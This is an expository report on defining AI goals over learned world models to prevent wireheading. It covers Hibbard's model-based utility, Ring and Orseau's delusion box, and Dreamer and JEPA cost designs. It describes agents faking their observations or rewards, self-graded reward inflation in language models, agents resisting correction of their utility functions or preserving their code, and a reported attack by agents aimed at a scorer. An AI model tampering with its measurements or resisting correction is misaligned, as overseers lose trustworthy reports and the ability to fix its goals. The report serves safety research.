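# Defining an AI's utility over a learned world model, and locating the variables it refers to

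## Agents, world models and the wireheading problem

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and AI theorists often describe an agent as a system that chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The agent's designer must decide what the function takes as input. Usually the input is a reward signal or some feature of the agent's observations, but it can also be the agent's own model of the world, so that utility depends on what the model represents as true. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed this approach for agents that learn their models, because an agent whose goal concerns its own inputs has a reason to falsify them. The designer must then find the intended variable, such as "humans are happy", in a learned model whose structure nobody designed in advance.

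### Actions, observations and expected utility

The formal setting is a loop in which, at each time step t, the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o. The sequence of all actions and observations so far is the agent's history, h. The environment has a state that the agent cannot see directly, which might include the mood of a person in the next room. Each action changes this state, partly by chance, and the new state produces the next observation.

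In this setting a utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. The agent also needs beliefs, which take the form of a probability ρ(o | ha) that observation o will follow if it takes action a after history h. The value of an action is then

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over every possible observation o.

To value an action, the agent considers everything it might observe next, multiplies the value of each resulting history by its probability, and adds up the results. The value of a history is its own utility, weighted by how much that time step counts, plus the value of the best action available after it. Suppose an agent in a care home has one step left and can either play music or start a conversation. It expects music to lead to a history of utility 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to one of utility 0 otherwise, so playing music has a value of 0.40. It expects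 conversation to lead to a history of utility 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, so starting a conversation has a value of 0.55. The agent therefore starts a conversation.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, pattern their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history. No computer could run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it. Utility can also depend on things outside the agent's history. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines it on complete trajectories, including hidden states. The agent never sees those states, so it has to average over them too, using its own world model.

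### Latent variables and world models

Hibbard gives an everyday example of such an account. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen. Because he could hear nothing, he believed that they were resting and judged them reasonably happy. He inferred this from the silence and from his knowledge of the house and the dogs. The dogs' happiness is a latent variable in his model, meaning a quantity that he does not observe directly but infers from what he does observe.

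A world model is the part of an agent that holds such estimates and predicts how they will change. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a probability distribution over the next latent state, the next observation and the reward, given the current latent state and the agent's action. Where the agent sees only part of its environment, an encoder infers the current latent state from the history. The agent can try out a plan inside the model before acting, because the predictions depend on its actions and it can feed each predicted state back in to predict the next one. The model only has to represent the aspects of the world that are useful for prediction and control, so it may not have a separate variable for a person's happiness.

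Programmers can write some world models by hand. In Hibbard's example, chess, the rules are completely known, so the designer can write them down and knows exactly which entry in memory stands for the white king. The physical world is too complex and changeable for this, so the designer instead supplies a general architecture and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Levine takes learned world models to be the normal case for AI agents. Designers may still reserve a component for the world model, so that they at least know where to look for it. But a network trained for another purpose may also come to represent its surroundings, and then it is unclear whether it has a world model at all.

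*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria for deciding whether a network contains a world model. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network takes a camera image of a real living room as input and outputs motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps activations from the middle of the network to the same position that a person would read off from the room itself. The mapping from the room to the floor plan must also be simple, or at least intelligible to a human. Without these restrictions the definition would be empty, because a sufficiently complicated function could compute the position itself, and the network would wrongly be counted as containing the model.

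Some trivial cases still qualify, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts it directly from the input. Tables of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding geography inside a language model does not prove that it was learned in this sense. Elsewhere in this report, "learned" means only "not written by a programmer". A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function extracts it from the output either. If the task is to report the sentiment of a text, for example, a representation of sentiment partway through the computation is not emergent, because the output already contains it.

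The model must also be "causal", meaning that its value helps determine some aspect of the output. Researchers can test this by intervening on that value. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. A causal world model may also be "local", meaning that it holds only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that the world models in general-purpose systems will be local at best.

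Good performance alone does not satisfy the criteria, because a lookup table can predict every next position in noughts and crosses without modelling the game. However, the criteria require only that a network represent the current state of the world. A planning agent must also predict what its actions will do, and a network can meet the criteria without being able to do this.

### Three places to define a goal

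Take the goal "humans are happy", and give it to the agent in the care home.

The designer can define the agent's utility on a reward signal. Each resident has a green button to press when happy, and each press sends the agent a reward of 1. The utility of a history is then the latest reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes this formally as a special case of a utility function on histories, in which what the agent receives at each step splits into an ordinary observation and a reward, and utility depends only on the reward.

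Alternatively, the designer can define the goal on the observations without a button, for instance as the number of smiling faces in the camera image. Levine describes a version of this from theoretical neuroscience, called active inference, in which the goal is a probability distribution over observations. A creature whose distribution puts almost all its probability on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The logarithm of those probabilities is an ordinary utility function that depends only on observations.

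If the goal is instead about the modelled state of the world, utility depends on a latent variable, the agent's estimate of how happy the residents are. Buttons and smiles still matter as evidence, since the agent has no other access to the residents. A resident who smiles out of politeness adds one to the smile count but may not raise the estimate. The estimate also rises for a contented resident asleep in a dark room, whom the smile count misses. If the agent has just taped down a button itself, the signal from that button is no longer evidence about its owner.

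Levine warns that an agent trained with reward signals often does not have reward as its goal, especially when it operates in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in. The arguments that follow concern agents that maximise reward by definition, however they were produced.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the measured success of a goal by tampering with the measurement or its inputs instead of achieving the goal. The name comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected their food to activate a wire to the pleasure centres of their brains. The care-home agent wireheads if it presses the green buttons itself.

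*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. In the more familiar kind, the measurement works as built but captures the intention badly. For example, if residents also press the button when they get biscuits, an agent can exploit this by handing out biscuits all day, and a better measure would help. A wireheading agent interferes with the measurement by pressing the buttons itself, and it would interfere with a better button just as readily.

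*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses symbols to distinguish the inner reward from the reward the agent receives. A chess judge looks at the board and issues an inner reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives d(inner reward), where the function d represents any changes to the signal on the way. If the agent has altered its sensor so that it always reports 1, then d returns 1 for every input, and the agent receives the same reward for a loss as for a win.

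### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use such a d if they could choose it freely. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which applies a function to each observation from the inner environment before the agent receives it. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment and a program that sets the box's function. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know at first that its actions have this structure, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a suitably high probability P to the box's existence.

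Consider the reward-maximising agent first. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and r is the average reward per step that the agent would earn honestly. If it uses the box and the box exists, it collects 1 at every step. If there is no box, assume the worst, that it collects nothing. Using the box is therefore worth at least P. Now suppose that it stays honest. If the box exists, the agent earns r. If there is no box, assume the best, that it earns 1. Honesty is then worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The box wins for certain once

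P > P·r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.6 the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.75 the box is worth at least 0.75 and honesty at most 0.70. An agent that does well honestly must be more confident that the box exists before it switches (at r = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.91), but for any r below 1 it switches at some level of confidence. Ring and Orseau say that it does so "no later than" this point. It could switch earlier, because the derivation uses an upper bound on the value of honesty. If the honest reward were 0.6 whether or not a box existed, the agent would switch as soon as P passed 0.6.

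This agent needs to falsify only the reward. It can leave its other observations unchanged, so the care-home agent could still see accurately that the residents are miserable. Its utility function does not include their misery, so improving its perception would not help them.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves its value. The agent uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal. If the faked sequence takes three steps and the real route takes five, a probability of 0.25 that the box exists is enough to justify using it. Their prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to emit something predictable and blocks out the inner environment, which might be harder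 to predict. Unlike the reward-maximiser, both agents have to block their real observations to benefit from the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because its utility rises as its observations rule out candidate environments, and observations from a box that runs the agent's own program rule out very little. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its true environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. But the agent's utility does not depend on anyone's happiness, so it would not be much use in a care home. Hibbard objects that such agents have very specialised utility functions, whereas designers want agents for many purposes.

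Ring and Orseau present all this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and Hibbard notes that the arguments are incomplete as proofs despite their formal style. The inequality for the reward-maximiser is elementary, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions around it, above all that exploration will push P high enough. The three agents that use the box all compute their utility from observations that have already passed through it.

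A deluded agent would not necessarily be harmless. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue, for a simplified case, that the optimal reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve that code, because it can keep receiving perfect reward only while it survives.

### Wireheading in trained systems

If the agent can be certain that tampering is available, the argument becomes a short proof. Africa and Ting assume an action that always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions that yield at most some lower amount. An agent that acts honestly for one step loses at least the difference, and it can't make up the loss later because no step yields more than 1.

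They then tried it on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and the grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. With its own grade as reward, Llama reached a reward of about 0.95 on news summaries, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Models that received only the external score reached about 0.20 on both measures. Incentives don't explain all of the inflation, because self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they were the reward. The experiment also makes tampering very easy, since the model only has to write down a high number.

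Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a failure that the theory does not predict. He used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. They earned extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs", and in some runs an otherwise useless button reset all three at once. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The extra reward could never exceed 0.75 per episode, and an agent could earn more than that by solving the task on all 200 layouts he checked. The best policies he found pressed the button once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so it looks more like the easy reward disrupted their learning than like they made a calculated choice of delusion. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the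 task in every run he tested.

Agents have also focused on their scorers outside toy problems. OpenAI agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the outside evaluator METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

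## Model-based utility functions: the definition and a worked example

An agent that computes utility from its observations can gain by falsifying them, which the delusion box lets it do. Hibbard instead has the agent infer the model that best explains its full history of actions and observations, then compute utility from the states of that model. The designer has to state the goal before the agent has learned anything, so the goal starts as a specification, a description of the intended variable. The agent later has to match this description to some structure in the model.

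### Step one: inferring the model

In Hibbard's definition, a candidate model is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations, partly by chance. Q is the set of all candidate programs. From the history h the agent selects one of them:

λ(h) = the program q in Q for which P(h | q) · ρ(q) is largest.

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The other factor, ρ(q), is the probability the agent assigns to q before observing anything. For a program |q| bits long, ρ(q) is 2^−|q|, so each additional bit halves it. By Bayes' theorem, P(h | q)ρ(q) is proportional to the probability of q given h, so λ(h) is the most probable model given the history.

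Hibbard illustrates the first factor with a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would give those observations a probability of 0.125. The first program fits slightly better, but if the coin program is one bit shorter, it has twice the prior probability and the agent selects it. The agent would have to observe the same sequence 30 times before the better fit outweighed the one-bit difference in length.

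Hibbard's agent keeps only one program, whereas AIXI weighs every program consistent with its history. That one program represents uncertainty about what will happen as chance events. The utility function therefore has a single set of variables to refer to, while AIXI's designer would have to find "happiness" separately in each of infinitely many programs. Hibbard has in mind ordinary models such as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and dynamic Bayesian networks, which split the state into separate variables and give a rule for each one.

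No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best program. Hibbard suggests searching a finite set, such as the programs no longer than the history, and accepting a good model in place of the best one.

### Step two: computing utility from its states

As the selected program runs, it passes through internal states. Hibbard writes z for a complete sequence of them, which in the care home might be a resident's mood at every step so far. Many different sequences are usually compatible with the same history. The designer's goal takes the form u_q(h, z), the utility that the agent should assign if its history were h and the hidden states were z. Since the agent cannot see z, it takes an average:

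u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over every possible z.

The weight P(z | h, q) is the probability that the program went through the states z, given that it produced the history h. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) shows how to compute it. For each z, the agent multiplies the probability of those states given its actions by the probability of its observations given those states and actions. It then divides each product by the sum of the products over all z, so that the weights add up to 1.

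Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to a resident being happy before it looks at the camera image. Happy residents smile with probability 0.8 and unhappy ones with probability 0.2. Utility is 1 if the resident is happy and 0 if not. When the agent observes a smile, the joint probability of a smile and happiness is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and that of a smile and unhappiness is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability of happiness given the smile is therefore 0.48/0.56, so u(h) is about 0.86. Now suppose the agent has stuck a photograph of a smiling face over the lens. Under its model, the image shows a smile whether or not the resident is happy, so the smile is no longer evidence and u(h) stays at 0.60. A utility function that counted smiles in the image would return the same value in both cases.

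The example works only because the model accounts for the agent's past actions. Hibbard stresses that his utility function depends on actions as well as observations. Without its record of its own actions, the agent could not tell a real smile from a photograph it had put there itself. The utility functions that led Ring and Orseau's agents into the delusion box used observations alone, so Hibbard's result does not contradict theirs.

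Hibbard would ideally compute utility from the actual state of the world, but no agent has access to it. The agent instead infers both the model and the hidden states from its history, so u(h) is still formally a function of that history. The new function therefore fits into the formula for the value of an action without changing the rest of the agent. It is also computable, unlike AIXI, if the agent uses one of the two finite kinds of model and the procedure for matching the specification always halts, even when it finds no match.

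When the agent plans, it evaluates imagined histories that extend into the future. Under the 2012 definition, it could in principle infer a different model from each of them. In the 2015 version, the agent infers the model once, from the history up to the end of its training, and uses that model to evaluate every longer history.

### Training and prior knowledge

At time step 1 the agent has no model from which to compute utility, so Hibbard gives it a temporary "training utility function" that motivates it to explore and learn. At time step M it switches to its mature utility function, which is computed from the model. Designers with experience of similar environments might fix M in advance, or the agent could set M itself by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In 2015 Hibbard suggested using the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent for training. That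 agent gains utility from observations that are improbable under its current beliefs.

A sharp switch makes sense only if the agent has nothing important left to learn. In many real settings it should keep learning, so Hibbard proposes mixing the two functions or alternating between them, perhaps returning to training whenever predictions get worse. He accepts that this may change the match between the specification and the model.

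In his later book, Hibbard notes that a utility function computed from a rough early model only roughly captures what the designers meant, so they will want it to improve along with the model. But an agent that is already maximising the rough version may calculate that the corrections would lower its score and act to prevent them. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents. The first only learns a model and reports it, without taking actions of its own. Because learning the effects of actions requires somebody to act, he adds many surrogate agents, each of which talks to a single person and learns nothing about society as a whole. The second agent then acts in the world, using the finished model. The designers can thus decide how much data and computing power to use for the model before any agent starts to maximise a utility function based on it.

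How the designer can write the mature utility function depends on what is known about the environment at the start. Hibbard distinguishes three cases.

| What the designer knows | Hibbard's example | How to define a model-based utility function |
|---|---|---|
| The whole environment | Chess | Program the model in advance and refer to its variables directly |
| Something, but not enough to program a model | The physical world | Write a specification that the agent will match to the learned model |
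| Nothing | None | Impossible |

Most of his proposal concerns the physical world. The specification can be almost anything that helps pick out the intended structure, such as text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or a mathematical description. For a person, it might contain a name, address, physical description and photographs. The structures could include a person's health, wealth or happiness, the debts and reputation of a business, inflation, crop yields or the concentration of a pollutant. Hibbard thinks people do something similar, as when a child learns a model of the world and then binds parts of that model, such as the child's mother, to its motivations.

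Hibbard argues that a reward signal does not solve the problem for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. To rely on a reward, the designer must already know that the environment contains an accurate source of information about what the agent ought to do. A goal defined on observations has the same trouble, since the designer cannot say which observations are good. Hibbard concludes that total ignorance of the environment rules out a model-based utility function and is a significant difficulty for any other kind.

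### A world with one hidden variable

Hibbard's first worked example has a goal that refers to something the agent never observes directly. The environment consists of three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false, which change at every time step by these rules:

- s = (previous r) xor (previous v), with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01
- r = previous s
- v = previous r

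"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent's actions do not affect these variables. Unless the rare flip of s occurs, they repeat a cycle of seven configurations, shown here with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Step in the cycle | s | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

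The one remaining configuration, with all three variables false, repeats itself until a flip ends it.

The agent has two observation variables, o and p. Normally o shows the value of s, and p shows the value of v. The agent also controls four action variables. If it sets b to true, then o shows whatever value the agent has chosen for c, and p shows whatever it has chosen for d. This is the delusion box, and an agent that uses it cannot observe the environment. The fourth action variable, a, serves only as the agent's guess at the value of the intended variable, which the specification describes only as the one that neither o nor p shows. The mature utility function is 1 when a equals that variable and 0 otherwise.

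During training the agent has to infer that such a variable exists. When it leaves b false, it sees o and p cycle through a sequence of seven pairs. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a cycle of seven, so there must be at least three variables behind them. The agent can also blind itself for a few steps and then look again. The sequence has usually advanced as it would have anyway, so the memory of it must be in the environment and not in o and p.

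To find the rules, Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values. Only the rules above reproduced the observed sequence, and the program found them twice because the two inputs to xor can go in either order. He presents this as an argument, not a proof, that the agent is very likely to learn the right model, because chance can mislead the agent. For example, if s happened to flip mostly when the agent had set a to true, the agent might learn a model in which its guesses disturbed the environment. Longer training makes such coincidences less likely.

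The primes in s′, r′ and v′ distinguish the variables in the learned model from the real ones. The agent looks for a variable in its model that neither o nor p shows, and r′ is the only one. The specification therefore binds to r′, and the utility function becomes "1 if a = r′, and 0 otherwise". The average of this utility over the states the agent considers possible is the probability that its guess is correct.

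Binding would have failed if the model had contained no unobserved variable, or two of them, because the description would not have matched exactly one variable. It also depends on the model using these three variables, and a different set might have predicted the observations equally well. Hibbard answers that human designers will usually know enough about the environment to write a specification that works. His example is an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, which has to recognise both John Smith and his health in its model.

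### Why the agent does not blind itself

An agent that keeps b false can guess r correctly every time. The current r is the previous s, which the agent observed in o one step ago, so it only has to copy the last value of o. The random flips cause no errors, because the agent has already seen the flipped value by the time it reaches r. Its utility is therefore 1 at every step. In his 2015 book, Hibbard writes that this agent would be right in 99% of steps. It could predict the next value of s that often, but under his equations it can guess r correctly at every step.

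If the agent blinds itself, it has to rely on its model, which is correct but cannot predict the flips. After an unseen flip, the real state differs from the predicted one, and the pattern of differences follows the same rules as the state itself. The pattern therefore cycles through the same seven configurations. Since r is true in four of them, a single flip makes the agent's estimate of r wrong at four out of every seven later steps. When errors from two flips fall on the same step, they cancel out.

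After seven blind steps, there have been four moments when a flip would have reversed the current value of r. With m such moments, the estimate is right if an even number of those flips took place, which has probability (1 + 0.98^m)/2.

| Blind steps | m | Probability that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

These figures are calculated from Hibbard's equations. In his proof, he states only that the estimates become less accurate, and in 2015 he adds that an agent that stays blind will be right half the time.

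If the agent blinds itself for even one step and then looks again, it has to guess the next r from a prediction of s, and its expected utility at that step falls from 1 to 0.99. Setting o and p to values it chooses does not make up for this loss, because its utility does not depend on o or p, and its model represents b, c and d as having no influence on r. An agent in the same world with a utility of 1 whenever o is true would earn 1 in about half of all steps if it left its observations unaltered, and in every step if it set b and c to true. It would therefore set them to true, however good its model was.

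Hibbard generalises from this example that an agent must "sharpen the probabilities" of the hidden states to maximise a model-based utility function, and that it can do so only by continuing to observe. This is true of his example because the agent's best guess depends on what it has seen. In general, better information does not raise expected utility by itself. In the care home, the agent observes a smile with probability 0.56, which raises its estimate of happiness to 0.86, and no smile with probability 0.44, which lowers the estimate to 0.27. The weighted average is 0.60, the same as the agent's estimate before it looked.

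Observation is useful when the agent can act on it. Suppose that a visit always reverses the resident's mood. An agent that cannot observe the resident does best to stay away, which leaves the resident happy with probability 0.60. An agent that looks first, and visits only when it sees no smile, leaves the resident happy with probability 0.80. So a model-based utility function removes the gain from faking observations, and the usefulness of real ones gives the agent a reason to keep looking. Hibbard's example has both features, but whether real observations are useful depends on the task.

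### A second example, and the limits Hibbard states

In the second example, the goal refers to a variable s that the agent can observe but must predict. s takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it until the next change. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action at the previous step equals the current s. Hibbard says that the agent can predict s correctly at three of every four steps and has to guess at the fourth, which gives an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Its average in the delusion box is 0.5, so again it will not choose to stay there.

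The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees each step's observation before making that step's prediction. In Hibbard's framework the agent acts first, so it would learn each new value one step too late and average 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

This example also shows how weak the preference for observation can be. Once the agent has seen a new value of s, it knows the value until the next change. It could look once and spend the next three steps in the delusion box without losing any utility. Its utility function gives it no reason to do this or to avoid it, so a small saving of energy would be enough to decide which it does.

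Hibbard acknowledges that in the extreme case of a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model and knows the current state can predict everything, so further observation has no value under its utility function. He replied in 2015 that the universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever reach this point. But the second example also includes randomness. The value of observing depends on whether and how soon chance events affect the variable in the goal. An agent whose goal concerns something very stable could stop observing for a long time.

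He is also clear that two examples do not make a general theorem. He proves that the agent in the first example, with the correct model and the specification already bound to r′, will not use the box. He does not prove it for model-based utility functions as a class. (He does prove a separate result about self-modification, that under certain assumptions an agent will not choose to change its utility function.)

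The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He writes that inaccurate models lead to serious failures much simpler than wireheading. Model errors can affect the plans of any agent that plans with a model. When the utility function is defined over the model, they also affect the agent's goal, because an agent that is wrong about what a variable represents is also wrong about what has utility.

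The largest gap is that Hibbard's paper assumes the utility function includes algorithms for finding the specified structures in the learned model, but does not describe them. He refers to existing research on recognising people and objects, but most of those methods classify images or other inputs, whereas his agent has to find the person inside a model it has built. In the two examples, the specification is a short phrase and the model has three variables with a known relation to the observations, so Hibbard himself can see from the equations which variable the phrase means.

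### Reward predictors in Dreamer

Some current AI systems share the general structure of Hibbard's agents, with a learned model of the world and a separate function that scores the model's states. One example is Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents that improve largely by practising inside their own world models. In the original version, described in *Dream to Control* (2019), a transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, and a reward model predicts a reward from the latent state. The agent simulates what would follow from states it has encountered in real experience, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximise the expected sum of predicted rewards.

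The transition model corresponds to Hibbard's q, the latent states to z and the reward model to u_q. Dreamer samples sequences of states rather than averaging over every possible one, which would be impractical.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that also follows Hibbard's order. It first learns a world model from video, some of it labelled with the player's actions, without using rewards. The developers then add a "reward head", a small network that takes the main network's internal activations as input and learns to predict the rewards recorded in a dataset for a given task. In the last phase, they freeze the main network, and the agent practises on imagined sequences scored by the reward head. Only the policy and an estimate of long-term value continue to change.

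Trained this way on recorded play alone, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues also let information flow from the representation of the world to the parts of the network that handle the task, but not back. The predicted future therefore depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its task. The researchers consider this crucial because the model could otherwise learn to treat the task itself as a cause of events.

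The important difference from Hibbard's proposal is that Dreamer's designer supplies examples of rewards instead of describing a variable for the agent to find. The reward head learns whatever function of the latent state best predicts those rewards, so its output is still an estimate of a signal, even though its input is the modelled state of the world. If the care-home agent learned this way from recordings of button presses, its reward head would learn to predict presses rather than happiness.

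The design remains standard in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it in essentially the original form, with rewards predicted on imagined latent states. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, include a utility function over actions and states in their definition of a causal world model. In their example, a robot's model contains a red block, a blue block and a goal region as distinct entities, so the goal can refer to the red block directly. They note that Dreamer's learned states need not correspond to entities like these.

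A latent state might not even contain the variable that the designer wants. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a known result from the theory of decision-making that a state can hold everything needed to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect the reward. Dreamer partly avoids this problem because training on rewards can shape the latent state. Hibbard's agent selects its model only by how well and how briefly the model explains the history, so it does not avoid the problem this way.

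### Cost modules in LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in 2022 that comes closer to Hibbard's idea of a goal fixed in advance. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a learned world model and a "cost module" that measures the agent's discomfort as a single number. Cost is utility with the sign reversed, so the agent acts to keep it low. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It covers such things as damage to the agent or violations of built-in constraints. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost.

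To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the states that would follow. In the lecture slides of LeCun (2022), the cost module evaluates each predicted state. Because all the modules are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost, and can improve the whole sequence step by step. It then carries out the first action.

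A fixed intrinsic cost has to read a state whose format is learned in training. For a damage sensor this may not matter much, because engineers know what the signal means. For "humans are happy" it is Hibbard's binding problem again, and here the cost function cannot adapt to the learned format. The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* focuses its criticism on the intrinsic cost. It accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem about that module. Meta AI's own description listed several unfinished parts, including how to train the critic.

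Research since then has concentrated on the world model, for which LeCun proposed a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of reconstructing the image, which makes planning faster. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one such robot model needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates images needs about four minutes. The disadvantage, also according to the survey, is that only another learned component can use the representation. A hard-wired cost module therefore cannot use it.

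JEPA planners usually avoid the question by specifying the goal with an image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from the standard procedure, in which the designer supplies an image of the desired outcome and the encoder turns it into a representation z_g. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts a final representation z. The cost is the average squared difference between z and z_g over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost.

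This doesn't require anyone to locate a variable, but all 327,680 numbers count equally. A care-home agent given a picture of contented residents in a sunny lounge as its goal would be penalised for drawing the curtains. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade et al., 2026) describes the results of earlier planners of this type as "promising yet still limited". It reshapes the representation so that distances reflect how hard it is to get from one state to another, while the work on latent goal costs replaces the plain distance with a learned cost.

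Some of the newest systems also introduce the goal while training the model, rather than afterwards. In *Traj-LeWM* (2026), a learned cost scores the whole predicted path as well as its end point, and also helps train the encoder that produces the representation. *LeWAM* (2026) trains the world model and the policy together from the start. Task-related training then influences which variables the model contains. This may make the useful ones easier to find, but the model is no longer a neutral account of the world to which the designer can add a goal later.

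LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports a $1.03 billion bet on the company. In September 2026, the newspaper Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reported a co-founder's statement that the company was still researching and building, and had no product plans or release date to announce.

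## Which kinds of wireheading this removes, and which remain

Hibbard proved that one particular agent with a model-based utility function would not falsify its observations. His reasoning extends to other agents, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that the care-home agent considers taping a photograph of a smiling resident over its camera. It has no reason to do so if all of the following are true:

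- Its model represents the camera image and the resident's mood as separate variables.
- Its utility function refers to the mood and not to the image.
- It scores the plan with the utility function it has now, whatever function it may have afterwards.
- Its model is accurate and stays accurate.

The agent then predicts that the photograph will change the image but not the mood, so it gains nothing from the plan. As *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out, the formula such an agent maximises does not contain the reward signal. But any of the four conditions can fail, and each failure leads to different behaviour.

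### Separating sensors from their causes

Training for accurate prediction will separate the image from the mood only if doing so improves some prediction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. When it steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there wherever it goes. To get the largest reward, the agent fills all four positions with fakes and then walks to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

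Because the view can clear, a model that predicts what the agent will see afterwards has to represent the real diamonds. If the fakes permanently filled the agent's view, nothing it saw from then on would depend on the real diamonds, and the model could leave them out without predicting any worse. Everitt and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict observations favors representing progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. The care-home agent's model might therefore have no variable for the misery of a resident who never shows it.

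In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over patterns in its environment. A commenter asked how a machine with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. As a partial answer, the grid world suggests that the machine can tell them apart when they lead to different observations later.

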